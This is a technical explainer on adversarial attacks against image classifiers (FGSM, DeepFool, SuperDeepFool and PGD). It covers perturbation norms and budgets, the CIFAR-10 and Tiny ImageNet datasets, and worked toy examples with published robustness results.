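# Five standard adversarial attacks and the attacked image datasets built with them

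## Adversarial examples, perturbation budgets and attacked datasets

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that a machine-learning classifier gives it a wrong label. In images, the alteration is usually either too faint for a person to notice or confined to one small region. The algorithm that computes the alteration is called an adversarial attack. Researchers develop attacks partly because real attackers might, and partly to measure how easily an attack can make a classifier mislabel inputs.

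Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They altered photographs so slightly that the difference was hard to see, and the image classifier AlexNet labelled all of the altered photographs as ostriches. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still about 50%. The small adversarial change works because of its direction, which the attacker computes from the classifier.

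The five standard attacks are DeepFool, projected gradient descent (PGD), two Carlini-Wagner attacks that measure the size of a change in different ways, and adversarial patches. They have many techniques in common. Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues (2021) ran all five on two datasets of small images in *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples*.

### Logits, loss and the gradient of the pixels

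An image enters a classifier as a list of numbers x, one for each colour channel of each pixel. The network turns that list into one score per class. These scores are the logits, z₁ to z_K for K classes, and the predicted label is the class with the highest one. A final function, the softmax, converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, so that people can read them as probabilities:

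p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The order never changes, so the largest logit and the largest probability give the same label.

Two quantities measure how well the classifier does on an image whose correct class is y. The cross-entropy loss is L = −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class. The loss is near zero when p_y is near 1 and grows without limit as p_y approaches 0. In the three-class example above, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. The margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, and it is negative when the image is misclassified. In the same example, the margin is 2 − 1 = 1 if the first class is correct.

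An attack can raise the loss without changing the predicted label. With ten classes, a loss below log 2 ≈ 0.69 guarantees a correct label, because the correct class then holds more than half the probability, and a loss above log 10 ≈ 2.30 guarantees a wrong one. Between these values, the label can be correct or wrong.

Training a network involves computing how the loss changes with each weight, then adjusting the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes how the loss changes with each pixel value. These derivatives form the input gradient, ∇ₓL, which has one entry per pixel value. A positive entry means that raising that pixel value slightly will raise the loss. Backpropagation, which is also used to compute gradients in training, computes the whole input gradient in one backward pass.

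A white-box attack can read the weights of the network it attacks, called the victim model, and so can compute its gradients. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, assume this complete access. They call the assumption conservative and realistic because an attacker who can only query a model can train a substitute, attack the substitute, and use the resulting images against the original. How well the images transfer varies a lot. When Szegedy and colleagues tested a second network on digits altered to fool the first, its error rate ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair of networks.

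An untargeted attack succeeds if the model assigns any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model assigns a particular wrong class t. Carlini and Wagner regard an untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate alternative to running a targeted attack at every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original image. Running every targeted attack takes nine runs per image with 10 classes and 199 with 200 classes. They chose t in three ways: at random, as the easiest wrong class to reach, and as the hardest. A targeted attack's success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the attacker chose t.

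### Norms, pixel scales and the two datasets

The perturbation δ is the altered image minus the clean one, value by value. Two norms, or measures of length, matter for the five attacks:

L2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²)

L-infinity: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

The L2 norm of a perturbation is its Euclidean length over all pixel values, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. Changing 100 values by 0.01 each gives an L2 norm of 0.1 and an L-infinity norm of 0.01. Changing one value by 0.1 gives the same L2 norm but an L-infinity norm ten times as large. Neither norm matches human perception very closely, and Carlini and Wagner decline to say which is best.

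Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justified the L-infinity norm by the limited precision of digital images. An image usually stores each value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, which loses any detail finer than 1/255 of the full range. A classifier should not react to changes smaller than that. The budget ε, the largest perturbation allowed, extends this idea to changes that the file can record but a viewer would probably miss. A common choice is 8/255.

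Budgets such as 8/255 are written as fractions because two pixel scales are in use. Image files store pixel values from 0 to 255, and most attack code divides them by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8 on the first scale is 8/255 ≈ 0.031 on the second. Papers do not always state the scale. Souri and colleagues list budgets of 4, 8 and 16, which make sense only on the 0–255 scale, since a budget of 1 on the 0–1 scale already permits any image. Preprocessing can add a third scale. Goodfellow and colleagues use ε = 0.007 in their well-known example of a panda that a network classifies as a gibbon. They equate this value with the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after the network's conversion to real numbers. On a 0–1 scale that bit would be worth 0.004, so the network's input range was evidently almost two units wide.

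The images used with the five attacks are much smaller than the panda image. CIFAR-10, described in Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, holds 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They are divided into ten classes of 6,000 images each, including airplane, cat, frog and truck. Every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers.

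Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It has 200 classes and images of 64×64 pixels. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for tiny-imagenet* gives 500 training, 50 validation and 50 test images per class, which makes 100,000 training images. Each image consists of 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers, four times as many as in CIFAR-10, so the largest perturbation within the same L-infinity budget is twice as long in L2.

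### How small a change, or how much damage

An attacker with a norm in hand can pose two different problems. One is to find the smallest change that produces a wrong label:

minimise ‖δ‖ over δ, subject to label(x + δ) ≠ y and every value of x + δ lying in [0, 1]

An attack on this problem is a minimum-norm attack. The other problem fixes the size of the change in advance and looks for the worst outcome within it:

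maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and every value of x + δ lying in [0, 1]

A fixed-budget attack searches for the perturbation within a set size limit that most increases the network's loss. Szegedy and colleagues had started with a minimum-norm attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation, measured in the L2 norm, that makes the network predict a chosen class. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, kept the L2 norm but dropped the target class. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) did much to establish the fixed-budget form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They wanted to train networks whose loss stays low even under the worst allowed perturbation, and finding that perturbation is the inner half of the training problem.

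The two problems tend to produce different images. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) describes a trade-off between them. Seeking a confident error favours large perturbations, and shrinking the perturbation reduces confidence. A good minimum-norm result lies just on the wrong side of the decision boundary, the surface where the margin is zero. A fixed-budget result often lies well beyond it, because leaving part of the budget unused does not improve the attack's result.

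Neither problem can be solved exactly in practice for a large network. The minimum-norm problem is non-convex and NP-hard for non-trivial classifiers, as *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) explains, and attacks in use at the time sometimes drastically overestimated the true minimum. Any distance an attack finds is therefore an upper bound on the smallest one. Similarly, when an attack fails at a fixed budget such as 8/255, a stronger attack might still succeed at that budget.

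Robust accuracy, the share of images that a classifier still labels correctly under perturbations up to ε, connects the two problems. If four images have smallest successful perturbations of 1, 3, 6 and 12, in units of 1/255, robust accuracy is 50% at a budget of 4/255, 25% at 8/255 and zero at 16/255. A minimum-norm attack estimates the entire curve of robust accuracy against ε in one run, since it finds a distance for each image. A fixed-budget attack estimates one point per run. With enough computing time, repeated runs can turn a fixed-budget attack into a minimum-norm one. Cinà and colleagues automate this for each image. They double ε after a failure or halve it after a success until they have bracketed the threshold, then narrow the bracket by binary search.

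Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that the more robust of two models at one perturbation budget, ε, can be the less robust at another. They tested this on defended CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public ranking that scores each model at a single ε. When they moved ε away from the reference value for the L2 norm, 17 of the defences moved at least five places in the ranking.

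DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack are minimum-norm attacks, and PGD is a fixed-budget attack. The other two are harder to classify. Cinà and colleagues class the Carlini-Wagner attacks as minimum-norm in every norm, but Souri and colleagues ran the L-infinity version with a fixed ε, as they did PGD. An adversarial patch attack limits which pixels may change and usually allows any change to them. Souri and colleagues also put an L-infinity limit on the patch, which makes it a fixed-budget attack on a small square.

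### The fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues uses most of these ideas in their simplest form. It addresses the fixed-budget problem in the L-infinity norm using one gradient.

Write g for the input gradient ∇ₓL at the clean image. For small changes the loss is nearly linear:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ

The budget lets every δᵢ range between −ε and ε independently of the others. To make the sum as large as possible, one sets δᵢ to ε wherever gᵢ is positive and to −ε wherever it is negative. In one line,

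x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Under the approximation, the loss rises by ε times the sum of the |gᵢ|. The formula uses only the signs of the gradient, so a pixel value that barely affects the loss moves as far as one that affects it strongly. This uses no extra budget, because an L-infinity budget limits only the largest change to any pixel value. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes a targeted version of the attack, which replaces y with the target class t and the plus sign with a minus sign to lower the loss for t.

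This crude method worked surprisingly well. With ε = 0.25 on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues raised a simple softmax classifier's error rate to 99.9%. With ε = 0.1 on CIFAR-10 images, preprocessed so that pixel values had a standard deviation of about 0.5, a convolutional network misclassified 87% of them. They took these results as evidence for their explanation of adversarial examples. If a network behaves almost linearly, thousands of tiny changes that all shift the output in the same direction add up to a large change, and the effect grows with the number of pixels. Random noise doesn't have this effect because its changes to the output mostly cancel out.

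FGSM can fail because the loss is only nearly linear. The gradient describes the loss close to the clean image, but may no longer describe it accurately after a full step of ε. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that on some datasets FGSM left a few images correctly classified however large they made ε. FGSM also always uses the full budget, even when a smaller change would be enough.

The later attacks address these faults in different ways. PGD takes many small signed steps, recomputes the gradient at each, and moves the image back within the budget whenever a step takes it outside. Mądry and colleagues describe FGSM as the one-step version of the same maximisation. DeepFool uses the same linear approximation as FGSM to estimate the distance to the decision boundary. A patch attack uses the gradient to change only the values inside the patch. The Carlini-Wagner attacks also follow input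 gradients, but they build on earlier work by Szegedy and colleagues, who combined distance and loss in a single sum, balanced by a constant c, and searched for the value of c that gave the smallest successful change.

### A classifier with two features

A linear classifier small enough to solve by hand gives exact answers to both problems. It has two features, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, in place of thousands of pixel values. For a point that belongs to class A, its margin over the only other class, B, is

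m(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.8

The point x₀ = (0.6, 0.5) has margin m = 1.8 + 2.0 − 2.8 = 1, so the classifier labels it correctly. With two classes, the softmax probability of the correct class is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which is 0.73 here, and the loss is 0.31.

A perturbation δ changes the margin by 3δ₁ + 4δ₂. To reach the boundary, that sum must equal −1. How small can δ be?

Under the L2 norm, the margin falls fastest in the direction opposite the weight vector (3, 4), which is perpendicular to the boundary. The weight vector has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so each unit of distance in that direction lowers the margin by 5, and by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality no other direction lowers it more. The smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary therefore has length 1/5 = 0.2. This perturbation is (−0.12, −0.16), and it moves the point to (0.48, 0.34), which is on the boundary because 3 × 0.48 + 4 × 0.34 =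 2.8.

Changing both features by t gives the same L-infinity norm as changing only one, so the smallest perturbation changes both. Lowering each by t reduces the margin by 3t + 4t = 7t. The point reaches the boundary at t = 1/7 ≈ 0.143, so the perturbation is (−0.143, −0.143).

In general, the distance to the boundary is the margin divided by a norm of the weights. This norm is their Euclidean length for an L2 attack and the sum of their absolute values for an L-infinity attack. In each case, it is the dual of the norm that measures the perturbation. *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (2015) derives closed forms of this type for a linearised network, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues build DeepFool on them. The point at distance 0.2 or 0.143 lies exactly on the boundary, where the margin is zero, and the label changes just past it.

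Each solution is best only in its own norm. The L2 solution moves x₂ by 0.16, more than the 0.143 that an L-infinity attacker needs. The L-infinity solution has an L2 length of √2/7 ≈ 0.202, slightly more than the L2 solution's 0.2. This gap is tiny with two features of similar weight, but it can be much larger in an image, where some pixel values matter much more than others.

FGSM is easy to follow on the same point. The gradient of the loss is −0.27 × (3, 4), both entries are negative, and so the method lowers both features by ε:

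| ε | New point | Margin | Loss | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.6, 0.5) | 1.0 | 0.31 | correct |
| 0.1 | (0.5, 0.4) | 0.3 | 0.55 | correct |
| 0.2 | (0.4, 0.3) | −0.4 | 0.91 | wrong |

At ε = 0.1, the loss rises but the predicted label stays the same. No attack could change the label within that budget, because the decision boundary is 0.143 away. FGSM is exact on a linear two-class model. Goodfellow and colleagues illustrate this with a logistic regression trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean digits to 99% at ε = 0.25.

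The toy classifier is misleading about scale. A change of 0.143 is about 36 steps out of 255, which a viewer would notice in a photograph. If the classifier instead had one weight for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, with the same margin of 1 and the same average weight size, the boundary would be 1,536 times closer in L-infinity distance. Real networks do not keep their weights at the same size as images grow, so this figure does not predict how close their boundaries are, but it shows how a budget as small as 8/255 can be more than an attack needs.

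### Attacked datasets

An attacked dataset is a stored copy of a dataset in which adversarial examples, made against specified victim models, replace the clean images. Researchers can use it to test many classifiers or detectors on the same altered images without rerunning the attack, which can take a thousand steps per image. They can also label each image with the attack that produced it. Souri and colleagues needed these labels to train a network that recognises an attack from the traces it leaves.

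## DeepFool and the nearest decision boundary

DeepFool is an untargeted attack that looks for the smallest L2 perturbation that changes a classifier's label. At each step, it makes a linear approximation of the network, finds the approximation's nearest decision boundary, and moves the image there. It repeats this until the label changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues designed it to measure robustness on large datasets, for which the older method of Szegedy and colleagues was too slow.

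### From a flat boundary to a curved one

For any linear classifier with two classes, the margin is m(x) = w·x + b, and the shortest path to the boundary runs along the weight vector w, as it did in the toy classifier. Moving the point by −t·w lowers the margin by t‖w‖₂², so the margin reaches zero when t = m(x₀)/‖w‖₂². The smallest perturbation is therefore

r = −(m(x₀) / ‖w‖₂²) · w

In the toy classifier, this gives the same perturbation as before, (−0.12, −0.16), which moves the input exactly onto the boundary, where the two classes tie. To cross it, DeepFool multiplies the finished perturbation by 1 + η, where η is a small overshoot. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set η = 0.02. With this value, the perturbation becomes (−0.1224, −0.1632), the margin becomes −0.02, and the label changes.

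A network's margin is not linear, but close to the current image xᵢ it is roughly m(xᵢ) + ∇m(xᵢ)·r. DeepFool sets this expression to zero and solves it in the same way, with the gradient in place of the weights:

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ − (m(xᵢ) / ‖∇m(xᵢ)‖₂²) · ∇m(xᵢ)

It then computes a new gradient at xᵢ₊₁ and repeats. This is Newton's method for finding a zero of a function, applied to a function of many variables. It also amounts to gradient descent with a step size that the formula sets at each step, so the user has no learning rate to tune.

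An example with a curved boundary shows how DeepFool iterates. Suppose the margin is m(x) = x₁ + 2x₂² − 0.5 and the point starts at (0.5, 0.5), where the gradient is (1, 2).

| Step | Point | Margin | Length of perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.08 | 0.224 |
| 2 | (0.367, 0.261) | 0.003 | 0.274 |
| 3 | (0.366, 0.259) | 0.000005 | 0.276 |
| After overshoot | (0.363, 0.254) | −0.008 | 0.281 |

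The margin shrinks very quickly but stays positive, because on this curve the linear approximation always slightly underestimates the distance to the boundary. Without the overshoot, the steps would keep getting smaller and the label would never change.

The result is also slightly too long. The nearest point on this boundary is (0.326, 0.295), at a distance of 0.269. DeepFool's first step is by far its longest, and it follows the gradient at the starting point, which leans more towards x₂ than the perpendicular to the boundary does. Later steps add to the first without correcting its direction.

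### Many classes

With more than two classes, the image has one boundary with each rival class, and DeepFool has to choose between them. Let s be the label that the network predicts for the clean image, and let z_k be the logit of class k. The full algorithm is:

1. Start with x₀ equal to the clean image.
2. For every other class k, compute the logit gap f′ₖ = z_k(xᵢ) − z_s(xᵢ) and the gradient difference w′ₖ = ∇z_k(xᵢ) − ∇z_s(xᵢ).
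3. Estimate the distance to each boundary as |f′ₖ| / ‖w′ₖ‖₂, and let l be the class with the smallest distance.
4. Move the image to that boundary by adding rᵢ = (|f′ₗ| / ‖w′ₗ‖₂²) · w′ₗ.
5. If the network still predicts s, return to step 2. Otherwise, add up all the rᵢ, multiply the sum by 1 + η, and stop.

The nearest boundary need not belong to the class with the second-highest logit. Suppose a network's logits for a photograph of a dog are 5 for dog, 4 for cat and 3 for frog. If the gradient difference has length 5 for cat and 20 for frog, the estimated distances are (5 − 4)/5 = 0.2 for cat and (5 − 3)/20 = 0.1 for frog. DeepFool moves the image towards frog, because the frog logit catches up with the dog logit over a shorter distance. It chooses the class again at every step, so the image can start towards one class and end in another.

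The linearised decision boundaries form a polyhedron around the image, and DeepFool moves the image to the closest face. If the classifier is linear, one such move is the smallest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary.

The scores should be logits rather than probabilities. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) uses the network's outputs before the softmax. The version of the algorithm in *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025), which keeps the original overshoot of 0.02, describes a classifier that outputs class probabilities. Even for a linear classifier with two classes, a DeepFool step computed from probabilities lowers the margin m by sinh(m), its hyperbolic sine, when it should lower it by m. For the toy point with a margin of 1, sinh(m) is 1.18, so the step is 18% too long. For a confident prediction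 with a margin of 5, it is 74, so the step is about fifteen times as long as it should be. The softmax flattens out when the network is confident, so its gradient shrinks much faster than the gap between the probabilities grows.

### Other norms

To measure perturbations in another norm, DeepFool changes how it measures the gradient difference. For an Lp norm, it divides |f′ₖ| by the Lq norm of w′ₖ, where q = p/(p − 1), and picks the class with the smallest result. For L-infinity, q is 1, and the step becomes

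rᵢ = (|f′ₗ| / ‖w′ₗ‖₁) · sign(w′ₗ)

where ‖w′ₗ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. Every pixel value moves by the same amount, as in FGSM, but the formula chooses the amount. In the toy classifier, it again gives 1/7.

### Settings, and the missing budget

*Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) lists three settings for its implementation of DeepFool: the maximum number of iterations, the number of classes to test, and a termination criterion that prevents vanishing updates. The overshoot prevents these vanishing updates, as the curved example shows.

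The maximum number of steps is a safety limit. Raising it affects only images that have not yet crossed a boundary. Souri and colleagues allowed 50 steps, but even a higher limit can be too low for some networks. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) allowed 100 steps in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, and DeepFool changed the labels of 99.7% of CIFAR-10 images but only 75.4% of handwritten digits. It averaged 98 gradient computations on the digits, compared with 25 on CIFAR-10, so many of the failed runs had presumably reached the limit.

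The number of candidate classes mainly affects the amount of computation. Each step needs a gradient for every candidate class, which means 10 gradients on CIFAR-10 and 200 on Tiny ImageNet. Testing only the ten classes with the highest logits would cut the computation for a Tiny ImageNet step by a factor of about twenty, but could miss a nearer boundary with another class. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* describes a larger reduction for its own attack, FAB, which also projects images onto linearised boundaries. FAB can fix one rival class in advance and compute only the gradient of the difference between two logits, so the amount of computation no longer depends on the number of classes in the dataset.

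DeepFool has no ε setting because the size of the perturbation is an output of the attack. Some researchers add a budget anyway. *Towards Quantum Enhanced Adversarial Robustness with Rydberg Reservoir Learning* (2025) shrinks any finished perturbation longer than ε to length ε. This keeps every image within the limit but usually undoes the attack. In the toy classifier, DeepFool's perturbation is 0.204 long after the overshoot. Shrinking it to a budget of 0.1 leaves a margin of 0.5 and a correct label. A dataset built this way would contain many altered images that the victim model still labels correctly.

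DeepFool moves an image away from the label the network predicts, even if that label is wrong. If the network mislabels a clean image, the attack can therefore push it into the correct class. Anyone building an attacked dataset with DeepFool has to decide how to handle such images before running it.

### The 2015 experiments

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with FGSM and with the penalty method of Szegedy and colleagues, which minimises a weighted sum of distance and loss. For each image, they divided the L2 length of the perturbation by that of the image, then averaged the ratios over the test set. The table gives these averages, with the time per image in brackets.

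| Network and dataset | DeepFool | FGSM | Penalty method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network-in-Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 (1.1 s) | 0.12 (0.18 s) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 (0.22 s) | 0.13 (0.05 s) | 0.039 (over 7 s) |
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 0.20 (0.11 s) | 1.0 (0.02 s) | 0.25 (over 4 s) |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 (0.8 s) | 0.047 (0.08 s) | no figure |

On the Network-in-Network model, a convolutional network with a test error of 11.5%, DeepFool found perturbations about the same size as the penalty method's and was more than 45 times faster. It usually needed fewer than three iterations. The ImageNet times were measured on a graphics card and the others on a 2015 laptop.

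The fivefold advantage over FGSM is less informative because part of it comes from giving DeepFool a separate distance for each image and FGSM a single distance for all of them. The researchers set FGSM's ε to the smallest value that made the network mislabel 90% of the images. The L-infinity comparison used the same 90% rule and showed a smaller gap on CIFAR-10, where DeepFool scored 0.008 against FGSM's 0.024 for Network-in-Network, and 0.015 against 0.028 for LeNet.

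Training each network for five more epochs (passes through the training data) on DeepFool examples alone raised robustness by about 40% for Network-in-Network and 50% for the digit networks. Test error on clean images fell slightly, from 11.5% to 11.2% for Network-in-Network. Training on FGSM examples instead raised that error to 21.2% and in some cases reduced robustness.

They attributed this to FGSM's perturbations being too large. A big enough change to a handwritten 1 can make it look like a 7, and a network that trains on it with the label 1 learns something false. To check this, they doubled and tripled the DeepFool perturbations before training, and the networks became less robust. The experiment supports their explanation. The reported gains are harder to trust, because they used DeepFool both to make the training images and to measure robustness, and a network can become harder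 to fool with one attack without becoming equally hard to fool with others.

### How close to the minimum?

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called the algorithm greedy and did not guarantee that it finds the smallest perturbation, but they believed its results were good approximations. Later tests found this to be true for some networks and badly wrong for others.

Rony and colleagues compared DeepFool with the much slower Carlini-Wagner L2 attack. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the median L2 perturbation was 0.150 for DeepFool and 0.145 for Carlini-Wagner. On ImageNet, DeepFool's median was smaller, at 0.27 against 0.40. But on a Wide ResNet, a much larger CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's median was 0.42 and Carlini-Wagner's was 0.13. With perturbations limited to a length of 0.5, the Wide ResNet's estimated accuracy was 38.3% based on DeepFool's results and 0.2% based on Carlini-Wagner's. Using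 DeepFool alone would therefore have made this undefended network seem considerably robust.

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* traces the excess to three features of the algorithm:

- DeepFool ignores the limits on pixel values when it computes a step, and clips the image to the valid range afterwards. Clipping can undo part of the step. In the toy classifier, a point at (1, 0.05) should move to (0.952, −0.014). Clipping the negative value to zero leaves it at (0.952, 0), with a margin of 0.056 and its label unchanged.
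- Each step starts from the current image and heads for the nearest boundary from there. Nothing draws the path back towards the clean image.
- The attack stops at the first wrong label, with no attempt to shorten the perturbation.

FAB changes all three. It applies the pixel limits within the projection, pulls each step towards the clean image, and moves back after every success to search for a closer adversarial image. Across 30 combinations of model and L2 budget on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, average robust accuracy was 56.1% under DeepFool and 35.6% under FAB with 100 restarts. In the worst case, DeepFool's figure was 91.4 percentage points above that of the strongest attack. FAB was allowed much more computation, so the comparison doesn't measure efficiency, but it shows how far DeepFool's estimates can be from the distances other attacks reach.

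DeepFool's first author co-wrote a follow-up eight years later, *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023). *SuperDeepFool* tests whether DeepFool's perturbations have two properties that any smallest L2 perturbation must have: it ends on the decision boundary, and it meets the boundary at a right angle.

To test the first property, they shrank DeepFool's perturbations for a CIFAR-10 network by various factors. If a perturbation is minimal, any shrinking should restore the original label. Most of DeepFool's perturbations still fooled the network until they were shrunk to about 90% of their length. To test the angle, they computed the cosine between the perturbation and the gradient at its end point, which is 1 when the two line up. The cosine was 0.89 for the simple LeNet, but 0.21 and 0.14 for two modern networks, a Wide ResNet and ResNet-18. A cosine of 0.14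 means an angle of about 82 degrees, so the perturbation ran almost along the boundary. This fits Rony and colleagues' finding that, on CIFAR-10, DeepFool did well on the small network and poorly on the large one.

The direction of DeepFool's perturbations was a bigger problem than their length. A line search, which shortens a finished perturbation to the smallest size that still fools the network, reduced DeepFool's median perturbation size on the Wide ResNet from 0.19 to 0.16. SuperDeepFool, which also corrects the direction, reached 0.10 without a line search and 0.09 with one.

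SuperDeepFool makes the correction with one extra operation. It runs ordinary DeepFool until the image x̃ crosses a boundary, then computes the gradient difference w at x̃ between the new class and the original one. This vector is perpendicular to the boundary there. The algorithm keeps only the part of the perturbation that lies along w:

x = x₀ + ((x̃ − x₀)·w / ‖w‖₂²) · w

If x has returned to its original label, DeepFool runs again from x, and the cycle repeats until a projected image keeps its wrong label. On the curved example, the projection shortens DeepFool's perturbation from 0.276 to 0.267, which is too short to reach the boundary. One more DeepFool step lengthens it to 0.270, compared with the true minimum of 0.269.

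The improvement on real networks was much larger. The table gives median L2 perturbations, with the average number of gradient computations per image in brackets. The last column gives the smallest median achieved by any of five other attacks, including FAB and Carlini-Wagner.

| Network and dataset | DeepFool | SuperDeepFool | Best of five others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.26 (14) | 0.09 (25) | 0.10 |
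| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 0.29 (19) | 0.10 (32) | 0.12 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.31 (23) | 0.09 (37) | 0.10 |
| ResNet-50 trained on adversarial examples, ImageNet | 1.36 (34) | 0.80 (49) | 0.81 |

DeepFool's median for the Wide ResNet is 0.26 here and 0.19 in the line-search experiment. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues do not explain the difference, but both figures are at least about twice the best result. They were testing their own method, SuperDeepFool, but the last column does not depend on it and shows that DeepFool's distances are roughly 1.7 to 3 times those that other attacks had already achieved.

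An L-infinity version of SuperDeepFool brought a similar gain. On a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples, DeepFool's median perturbation was 0.031, or about 8/255, and SuperDeepFool's was 0.019, just under 5/255. At the common budget of 8/255, about half of the images would therefore appear robust to DeepFool, although most of them have adversarial examples well within it.

The theoretical guarantees are still limited. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues proved that for two classes, DeepFool's steps converge to a point on the boundary if the boundary is close enough and the gradient changes slowly and never becomes too small. They did not prove that this is the nearest point. They have a separate result for the projection step, but none for alternating it with DeepFool's steps.

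Researchers still use the original algorithm to measure robustness. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* uses it to estimate "worst-case robustness" and to compare defences. Such a comparison is reliable only if DeepFool overestimates the distance by a similar factor for each network, which it doesn't always do. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with and without max-pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small region. With DeepFool, the median distance was 0.40 without the layer and 0.90 with it, which suggests that pooling more than doubled the network's robustness. With SuperDeepFool, the median distance rose from 0.16 to 0.21, an increase of about 30%.

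## PGD and the fixed perturbation budget

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes a maximum distance, the budget ε, as an input, whereas DeepFool returns a distance. PGD is an iterated version of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), and it already existed when Mądry and colleagues adopted it in 2017. They argued for training networks against it, and their experiments suggested that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

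### The min-max problem

Let θ stand for the weights of a network. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on clean images small. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each clean image with the worst loss within the budget:

minimise over θ the average over images of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training. If the true maximum loss for an image is below 0.69, no attack within the budget can change the label. If an attack misses that maximum, finding a loss below 0.69 does not guarantee that the label is safe from other attacks within the budget.

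In practice, training alternates between the two problems. For each batch of images, the attack computes adversarial examples, and the training algorithm updates the weights on those instead of the clean images, a procedure called adversarial training. Danskin's theorem justifies this update when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for a real network, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in the team's experiments.

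### The algorithm

1. Start from the clean image x₀ plus random noise, drawn uniformly between −ε and ε for each pixel value.
2. Compute the input gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by the step size α, up where its gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
4. Clip every value to the interval from x₀ − ε to x₀ + ε, and then to the valid range from 0 to 1.
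5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

Each PGD step computes xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))). A restart repeats the procedure from new noise. The attack succeeds on an image if any run succeeds.

The clip in step 4 is the projection that gives PGD its name. A projection moves a point to the nearest allowed point. The L-infinity ball of radius ε is a box in which each pixel value has its own interval, so clipping each value separately finds the nearest point. Valid pixel values also form an interval, so the two clips together are still an exact projection. With ε = 8/255 ≈ 0.031, a pixel whose original value is 0.02 can range from 0 to 0.051.

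The sign in step 3 gives the steepest step under the L-infinity norm, for the same reason as in FGSM, but within a smaller box of radius α around the current image. A step along the raw gradient would move values with small gradients by much less than α. Under the L2 norm, the steepest direction is the gradient itself, so L2 versions of PGD use the gradient divided by its length. Mądry and colleagues also used the sign for a practical reason: it makes α easier to choose.

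On the toy classifier, PGD starts at the clean point (0.6, 0.5), without noise, and uses α = 0.05. Each step lowers both features by 0.05 and the margin by 0.35. With ε = 0.15, the margin falls from 1 to 0.65, 0.30 and then −0.05, which changes the label at the third step. With ε = 0.10, the third step would leave the box, so clipping returns the point to (0.5, 0.4), and the margin stays at 0.30 however long the attack runs. No point in this box would change the label, since the boundary is 0.143 away.

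FGSM would have reached the same corners of the box in one step, because iteration helps only where the gradient changes along the way.

### The case for a universal first-order adversary

The inner problem has many local maxima, and a gradient-based search could easily stop at a poor one. To see how much this mattered, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points in the box around each of several handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images, continuing each run until the loss levelled off. For a given image and network, the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. The end points were about as far apart as two random points in the box would be, so PGD was finding many different maxima of nearly the same height.

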